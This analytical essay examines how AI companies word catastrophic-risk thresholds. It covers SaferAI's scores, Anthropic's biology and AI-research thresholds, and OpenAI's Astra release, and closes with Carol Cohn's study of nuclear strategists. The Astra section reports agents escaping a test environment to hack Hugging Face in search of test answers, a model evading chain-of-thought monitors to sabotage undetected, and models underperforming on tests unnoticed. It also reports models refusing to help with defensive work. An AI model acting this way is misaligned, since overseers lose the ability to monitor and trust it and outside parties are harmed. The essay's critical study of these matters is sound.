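| Amazon | People who are not experts | "Material uplift", enough to make and use a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft (High, known weapons) | People of medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough for extra expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

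Readers can't tell from the words alone whether "material" help is more than "meaningful" help or less than "significant" help. The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if both companies applied their own terms correctly.

Some companies set more concrete thresholds. Magic, which develops coding models, counts a model as dangerous if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This threshold is measurable, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would meet it.

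### Marks out of a hundred

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), current or former staff of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They gave equal weight to four areas of risk management: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance. Across these areas they set 65 criteria and scored each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each one. A company scores 0 percent if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 50 percent if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

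Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better using only what is already in published frameworks.

OpenAI was marked on whether it defines a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, which counts for four-fifths of the mark, and on how it arrived at one, which counts for the rest. It scored 50 percent for describing a tolerance in words, 10 percent for attaching probabilities to it, and nothing for expressing it fully as severity multiplied by probability. These three criteria count equally and average 20 percent. OpenAI scored nothing for its process, so its overall mark was four-fifths of 20 percent, or 16 percent. That was the second-highest of the twelve marks,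 after Meta's 22 percent. OpenAI puts a figure on severe harm but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

The design of the scoring scheme contributes a lot to the low marks here. Two of the three equally weighted criteria require probabilities, which no company provides. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no probabilities and didn't explain its process, would score only 27 percent.

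However, this part makes up less than 9 percent of the total. A score of 100 percent on it would have raised OpenAI's overall mark by only about 7 points. The low weight is surprising because one of the authors, Siméon Campos, argued in 2023 that declaring an acceptable level of risk is the core of risk management.

The weights given to the four areas affect the companies' ranking more than the general level of their scores. Without governance, which counts for a quarter of the total, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. G42's position also deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the authors disclose. No company scored above 49 percent in any area, so no weighting would bring a company's total to 50 percent.

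Stelling and colleagues take their criteria from a risk management framework that Campos published in 2025 with several colleagues, two of whom also worked on the scores. When Stelling and colleagues find that companies lack a risk tolerance, they are therefore applying Campos's standard to more documents, not independently confirming his criticism. They call the standard aspirational because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Still, anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, and Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 marks.

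It is harder to know whether another team would give the same marks. One researcher proposed each mark, two others reviewed them all, and the group discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. The authors give no figure for how often people scoring separately would agree. A comparison with METR's list of companies that have conditions for halting development suggests that separate scorers would sometimes differ widely. Google DeepMind is among the eight companies on that list but gets only 10 percent on SaferAI's nearest criterion. xAI is not on the list, yet it ties for the top mark of 50 percent, partly because SaferAI's criterion also covers halting a release.

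Stelling and colleagues also appear to make some errors. They write that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, although xAI's rule of 1 in 20 looks like one. In the appendix they praise DeepMind for naming three safety councils, but in the main text they report that DeepMind had removed those names from the latest version of its framework. Correcting these problems would not bring the median close to 50 percent, but a difference of a point or two between companies is not meaningful.

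The scores for each area are more informative than the total. In governance, the median is 20 percent, but a company that copied the best passages would score 75 percent. In risk analysis, the median is 17 percent, and a company that did the same would score only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, immature science is a better excuse for vague thresholds than for a framework with no internal audit or risk committee.

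The authors also compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for faster AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it wrote that it "may" do so. Neither company published a change log with its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed the wording because of something it had learned or to give itself more discretion.

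Other ratings put the companies in a different order. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and DeepMind 20 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also placed DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI graded only the text of the framework, while the other two also covered a company's wider conduct, including its safety research and its reports on particular models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review called STREAM, which found that no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

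A grade based on a company's framework can also be too low if the company is careful but publishes little, or too high if it is careless but promises a lot. For instance, xAI released its model Grok 4 without reporting the model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

### Who answers for harm

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety more generally. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents comprise 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Few of these are frameworks, so the study is better evidence about the language around the thresholds than about the thresholds themselves.

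They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language establishes who has authority and what a text omits as well as what it contains. One author drafted a list of labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Two authors tested the labels on samples and revised them, and then the first author labelled the whole collection. The team reread the documents for strategies such as metaphor, then compared the patterns across companies.

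The authors distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society. Google, for example, expected users to avoid trusting a system too much and governments to provide guidance, though it also placed companies "at the frontline of defense". The documents rarely made clear who would face consequences if a model harmed someone.

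The companies may be right to describe responsibility as shared, since a company can't pass laws or stop every user from ignoring a warning. That position looks worse next to what they wrote about regulation. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing AI liability rules, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". There are respectable arguments for both positions. But liability is one of the main ways the law makes someone answer for harm, so a company that wants others to share its responsibility but is wary of new liability leaves a gap in who answers for that harm.

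The frameworks do somewhat better than the wider collection. OpenAI's, for instance, specifies that the company's leadership decides whether to accept any residual risk, but not who would compensate the victims of a bad decision.

De and colleagues conclude that this language makes the companies seem legitimate and positions them as the natural stewards of AI safety. Labelling passages can show that a text encourages this impression, but not whether readers form it. A sceptical reader might find the talk of shared responsibility evasive and trust the company less. De and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest surveys, experiments, and studies of people as they read. Their study also had no comparison group, such as similar documents from drug makers or airlines, so it can't show whether AI companies spread responsibility more than other businesses do.

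### The same capability with ten times the harm

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compared the industry's practices with established standards. It reviewed the research literature for each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: those where scientists have no consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply what people already agree on. The paper describes its list as illustrative, so the number of problems at each stage doesn't show which stage is worst. Co-author Henry Papadatos also worked on SaferAI's scores.

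They write that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, the usual measure of risk in safety-critical industries. These thresholds often don't account for outside circumstances that affect how likely the harm is.

A formula that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks makes the difference clear:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

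Suppose, using invented figures, that two models get identical results on every cyber test and so are at the same capability level. Anyone can use the first model. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with it, 1 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the victims $10 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. The second model's developer sells access only to vetted customers, which cuts the attempts to 200, and monitors how they use it, which halves the success rate to 0.5 percent. With the same loss per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

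In the frameworks, capability thresholds are only meant to determine when safeguards are needed. The company is supposed to take access and monitoring into account later, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. But the frameworks set no limit on expected harm at that step, so they don't specify whether an expected harm of $100 million or $10 million is acceptable.

Filling in the formula is much harder than writing it down. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is tenfold before the calculation accounts for AI. They chose many of the other values themselves as illustrations, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit.

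They proposed a capability test as the minimum trigger for stronger cyber safeguards. A model would reach it if, within a fixed computing budget, it could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They stress that the case for this trigger doesn't depend on their dollar figures. They set out to measure expected harm but ended up relying on capability, which supports the companies' claim to have practical reasons for doing the same. It doesn't explain why companies leave words such as "material" undefined, because any tester can check whether a model completes the 32-step attack.

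Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The previous model is an especially weak baseline because it changes with every release. If each new model carried 20 percent more risk than the last, ten generations would multiply the risk by about six.

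Comparisons of this kind can be reasonable. European transport regulation applies the principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That rule allows no increase in risk, whereas an AI company can use a low marginal risk to justify a small increase. Ziosi and colleagues class the lack of comparable measures as a failure of implementation rather than a gap in the science, which suggests that companies could agree on a common baseline now if they wanted to.

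### What a low score means

The reviews of risk management agree that companies do not state what probability of severe harm they would consider unacceptable. The agreement between Stelling et al. and Ziosi et al. is only modest evidence, because the two reviews share an author and use similar standards. METR's collection is better evidence, because METR promoted these frameworks from the beginning and the thresholds it quotes also contain no such probability.

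Most of the low marks reflect missing content rather than misleading language. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks don't provide for one, and readers are unlikely to think they do. Cohere, which came last, openly declined to cover some risks that other companies include because it considered the research on them immature.

Other low scores come closer to saying that the wording misleads readers. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for describing its risk tolerance because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which sounds like a standard, but defined none of those terms. Stelling and colleagues think such flexibility may suit a document that helps a company learn, but not one that outsiders use to hold the company to account. By that reasoning, vague wording that would be harmless in a working paper is misleading in a document that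 the company presents to the public as a commitment.

The scoring can reward a reassuring tone. One criterion is a "strong tone from the top". Anthropic got half marks on it, partly for calling its policy a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The criterion is worth less than 1 percent of the total score, so it hardly affects the ranking.

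## What companies did when models reached the thresholds

Grading a framework's text cannot show whether the company follows it. Better evidence comes from occasions when a model reached a threshold, or came so close that nobody could tell whether it had. Three such cases are well documented: Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, OpenAI held back and then released its model Astra in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

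### Biology at Anthropic: safeguards without a verdict

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had set in advance and began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If staff could not make that case, a model needed stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

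The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

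In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution for a model that it could have declared to be below the threshold. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does.

However, Anthropic wrote that it had implemented the safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", so the case can't show what it would do if a threshold called for something ruinous. It had also just made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

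Companies can also switch safeguards on but fail to keep them on everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its screening that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger. The gap affected conversations with contractors, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to be seeking a weapon, so the lapse may have done no harm. But nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered it.

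The same risk report applied the rewritten threshold for novel weapons, which now requires a model to replace scarce experts and not merely to help. The Next Web reported Anthropic's finding that its models may give significant help to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. This finding doesn't establish that the models would have met the old threshold, which also required help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's own plan for this danger is word for word the same in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the July version. The rewording did change when Anthropic has to tell the public that a model has crossed the threshold.

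### Astra and the phrase "cannot rule out"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it occurred. OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but the company still paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its training systems more secure.

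On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. Under the framework, a model either meets a threshold or doesn't, so the phrase "could not rule out" in effect created a category between the two.

"Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because, like a buffer below a threshold, it gives companies a reason to act while they are still uncertain. But the phrase is nearly as vague as the "unlikely" that Siméon Campos criticised in 2023. OpenAI could have used it truthfully whether it thought the chance that Astra was Critical was 5 percent or 60 percent. The phrase may also become less informative as models improve, because a company may be unable to rule anything out once its models pass every quick test.

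OpenAI resolved its uncertainty within a month, announcing on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test that uses known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. It therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Separately, experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

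The threshold requires a model to do this in "many" such systems. One browser and one operating system are hardly many, though both are very widely used, so OpenAI must have generalised from them. This went against its commercial interest, since it could have asked for more tests and kept describing Astra as High. The decision is evidence that companies do not always read vague thresholds in their own favour.

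### What OpenAI delayed, and why

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical. At first, only a small group of testers received its most advanced cybersecurity functions. According to Forlini, the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI took three sets of measures that summer, for different reasons.

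| Occasion | What OpenAI paused or withheld | What it tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Isolation of training systems, monitoring, and alignment standards |
| "Cannot rule out", 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Encryption of weights, monitoring of all uses in which Astra acts through tools, alignment tests before internal use |
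| Release, 3 September | The most advanced cybersecurity functions, for most users | Refusals of harmful requests, extra caution with high-risk accounts, automatic stopping of unauthorised actions |

The reason for the longest delay is less clear. OpenAI held back certain large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for their training environment. It restarted the main run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI described this delay together with the Hugging Face pause, but by then it also suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

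OpenAI had started to slow down before it used the phrase. At a security conference earlier that week, a member of its technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A spokesperson later told Forlini that everything had paused after Hugging Face and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. The framework probably explains some of that extra time, but OpenAI would have had good reason to be careful without it, because its agents had just hacked another company.

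OpenAI also faced other pressures. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Forlini reported that OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Giving selected organisations the strongest functions first reduces the risk of misuse and introduces the product to the customers most likely to pay for it.

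### Whether OpenAI had a standard to meet

Under OpenAI's rule, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but its framework contains no such standard. The closest thing OpenAI published before the release was a passage in its 1 September announcement, which required safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the attacks that define the threshold, and that can "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. The passage did not define "robustly" or "rapidly".

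Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI continued some of Astra's development for 25 days before publishing even this general standard, although it may have had a more detailed one internally. If it applied only once OpenAI had formally classed Astra as Critical, OpenAI did not have to halt development, because it announced the classification and the requirements together. The framework supports either reading, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept the rule, which is the firmest in the three companies' frameworks.

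OpenAI did publish evidence for its conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT‑5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, to 8.5 percent. It is unclear whether that is sufficient. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be much lower, because tests of this kind omit the additional filters around the released model, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains. But OpenAI announced no maximum success rate for attacks on the whole system.

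The evidence about Astra's conduct is mixed. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

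OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did, and that when testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI added because Astra was Critical, so these findings weaken part of the case for release. OpenAI says that it relies mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as a second layer, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

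Another objection was that the release was too restricted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that the restrictions would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to protect themselves. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face was responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models refused to help and it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that Astra's abilities would help defenders but said that without suitable safeguards those abilities could also make attackers more effective. OpenAI expected its first safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, which is some evidence of caution because the friction affects its own customers.

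### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest any of the frameworks comes to a numerical threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research.

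Doubling the rate is more demanding than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a company increases its computing power threefold in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate means two years of such progress in one year. The second year multiplies the result of the first, so the total is not 18 but 81:

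9 × 9 = 81

Automated research mainly improves algorithms. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. At the old rate of threefold a year, that efficiency gain would take three years. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace.

Anthropic also warns against confusing the rate of progress with researchers' productivity, since doubling the effort may not double the progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, that would not have met the threshold, which is based on the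 rate of progress.

In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, according to a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the gain was fourfold, as the title suggests, doubling would have required a gain of roughly fortyfold. By October, staff with access to the best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold, and METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Self-reports are unreliable and other causes contributed to the speed-up, but Anthropic probably overestimated how far it was from the threshold.

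### How Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with one part for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Business Today (2026) described one benchmark in that version as the ability to compress years of scientific progress into a fraction of the time.

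The April version introduced a comparison with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that rate, because Anthropic uses AI. The July version kept this comparison and added a requirement that progress be double the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It also requires that a continuing trend seem "likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

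The second comparison can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose that AI had never improved faster than ninefold a year for long, and that good ideas had become so scarce that researchers without AI would now manage only threefold a year. With AI, they still manage ninefold, which would take two years at the threefold rate. AI has therefore doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, which meets the April version. It doesn't meet the July version, because ninefold only equals the best past rate.

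Anthropic gave almost exactly this situation as its reason for the change. It argued that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue as before, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That distinction is sensible, and a past rate is easier to measure than a hypothetical one. But both conditions must hold, so Anthropic still has to estimate the hypothetical rate. The change also made the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it while its models were speeding up its research. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

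Five weeks after the rewording, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models did not meet the threshold. According to a story on Webull, Anthropic estimated that research was significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast. On that estimate, the models would not have met the threshold under the April wording either, so the rewording probably did not change the conclusion.

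### From "not yet twice" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the internal evidence behind that report, including a survey of 16 staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. By August, the models did so well on Anthropic's most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic said this made it less confident in its verdict.

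METR then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data. It interviewed about 15 staff and studied unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

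The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Outsiders who look only at products on sale will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

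METR's findings do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had. She works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work. There are two reasons for doubt based on observed progress alone.

One reason is that the comparison is with a world without AI. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If progress doubled and a fifth of the increase had other causes, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. The actual rate would then be about 1.7 times the rate without AI (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than double. The figures are uncertain and the calculation is rough, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.

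The other reason is the baseline. Infobae reported that METR acknowledged progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Since July, Anthropic's threshold has required double the *fastest* sustained rate, so doubling the 2023 to 2025 rate might not meet it.

However, the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic *expects*, and the outlook was less ambiguous. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. On 10 November, five days after METR's report appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

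A rule triggered by what a company expects lets it act before the danger arrives, and Anthropic deserves credit for applying such a rule against itself. But outsiders can't tell when a company began to expect something. The word "expect" was already in the April version, and by August Anthropic had finished training at least one of the models that METR later studied. METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic may have learned something decisive between August and November, or it may have been slow to forecast what its data already suggested.

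Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second argument is stronger, since a faster race is the danger the threshold is supposed to warn about.

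Anthropic also had reasons for making the announcement that were largely unrelated to its policy. It was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a material risk from investors may be sued. The news may also have appealed to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the original filing as presenting self-improving AI as the core of the business plan. Silence would also have been awkward after METR's report, because McCandlish had just promised to explain where the company stood against its policy.

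### What meeting the threshold required

The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its promises to delay depend on how far along its competitors are. For models at this threshold, it plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Mowshowitz had anticipated this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

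If a risk report covers a model at this threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, has 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that reveals no confidential information. Anthropic still helps choose the reviewer and does not have to follow the advice. Before a model met the threshold, outside review was required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for it, and The Next Web noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

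Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, nine months after it dropped the rule that implied a pause at that point. Without the implied pause, the declaration was much less burdensome. This timing doesn't prove that the old rule would have failed. Under it, Anthropic might have paused, stretched the definition to avoid pausing, or dropped the rule in November instead. There is no way to know which, because the company removed the rule before it could be tested.

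### How far the thresholds bound the companies

In all three cases, the company proceeded, though the threshold affected how. Anthropic added safeguards and kept selling its models. OpenAI tightened its security and released Astra within a month of first suspecting that it was Critical. Anthropic's research continued to accelerate, even though its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. An if-then rule requires a halt only when safeguards are missing, so a defender can argue that the rules worked as intended. That argument depends on the safeguards being adequate, which each company judged for itself while wanting to proceed.

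Each company classed its own model as more dangerous than the evidence strictly required, which contradicts the most cynical view, that companies will always find a way to declare a model safe. But all three decisions had manageable consequences. ASL-3 imposed a reasonable burden, Astra was some weeks late, and the research threshold mostly brought more scrutiny. This is roughly what people would have predicted whether they think thresholds constrain companies or think they do so only when it is convenient.

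The three cases come from two companies and became known because those companies announced them, so they are a small and non-random sample. A company that never ran the decisive test, or read an ambiguous result as a pass, would have had nothing to announce. METR's investigation is a partial exception, but Anthropic invited METR in and controlled what it could publish. Better access would not fully solve the problem, because the models' behavior may distort the results. Anthropic's prospectus says that models' awareness of testing creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without being caught.

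## What fieldwork and history show about similar language elsewhere

AI companies have written about catastrophe in administrative terms only since 2023, and few of their thresholds have been seriously tested. Nuclear strategists, oil companies, space engineers and reactor designers began writing this way decades earlier. Researchers watched some of them at work and reconstructed the decisions of others after disasters.

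### Carol Cohn among the nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn, an opponent of nuclear weapons, joined 47 other college teachers at a workshop on nuclear strategy. After two weeks of listening to men calmly discuss nuclear war, she wanted to know how they could think that way, so she stayed for a year at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes what she heard and how it changed her.

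She coined the word "technostrategic" for the strategists' language because their strategy and technology were inseparable. Their ideas changed when the weapons changed, and they reasoned with mathematical models, game theory and systems analysis. They described some weapons and attacks as "clean". A "clean bomb" releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "surgically clean" strike was meant to destroy the enemy's missiles and command centres and little else, although government estimates of the deaths from one ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

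Cohn expected this language to shock her, but she didn't expect to enjoy it. She found that the words were fun to say and gave her a feeling of control, and the more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she asked questions in ordinary English. They answered at length once she switched to their jargon, but she could no longer say what worried her. The experts had no usable word for peace, and their nearest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons.

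Euphemism was only part of her explanation. She doubted that making planners say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would change much, because they counted weapons, not people, in their theories. She quotes an article about a hypothetical world in which each missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side fires all of them, it destroys 500 and has none left, while the other side still has 500. According to the article, the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That is correct as a count of missiles, but it leaves out the thousand nuclear explosions that have devastated the victim's country.

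Cohn's evidence for the effect of the language is largely her own experience, and other things in her life also changed that year. She describes luxurious rooms, a large fee for attending, and lunches with prominent political figures, any of which might have softened her criticism. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a lecture for a course on nuclear weapons, Musgrave argues that people change because they want to belong to a powerful group, and that their language changes afterward. He also points out that Cohn studied one small American circle, and he finds her account of the men's hidden drives speculative.

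The experience of Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who later studied a nuclear weapons laboratory, supports Musgrave's explanation. For years he feared that he would die in a nuclear war. According to MIT News, his views began to soften when he debated an impressive weapons scientist at a local high school, three years before he moved to the laboratory for his fieldwork. University of California Press, which published his book, reports that many of the laboratory's scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral. People with such convictions may not need soothing language to continue their work.

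Cohn herself suspected that technostrategic language mostly served as a "gloss" over decisions that officials had made for other reasons. If so, changing the language would not have improved the decisions, though it might have made bad ones harder to defend in public. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, still treats the effect on policy as an open question. But Larkin, who read Cohn as a student and became a nuclear scholar, confirms that the language affects the people who use it. She has caught herself feeling frustrated with newcomers who recoil from the jargon, and now thinks their reaction is probably the normal one.

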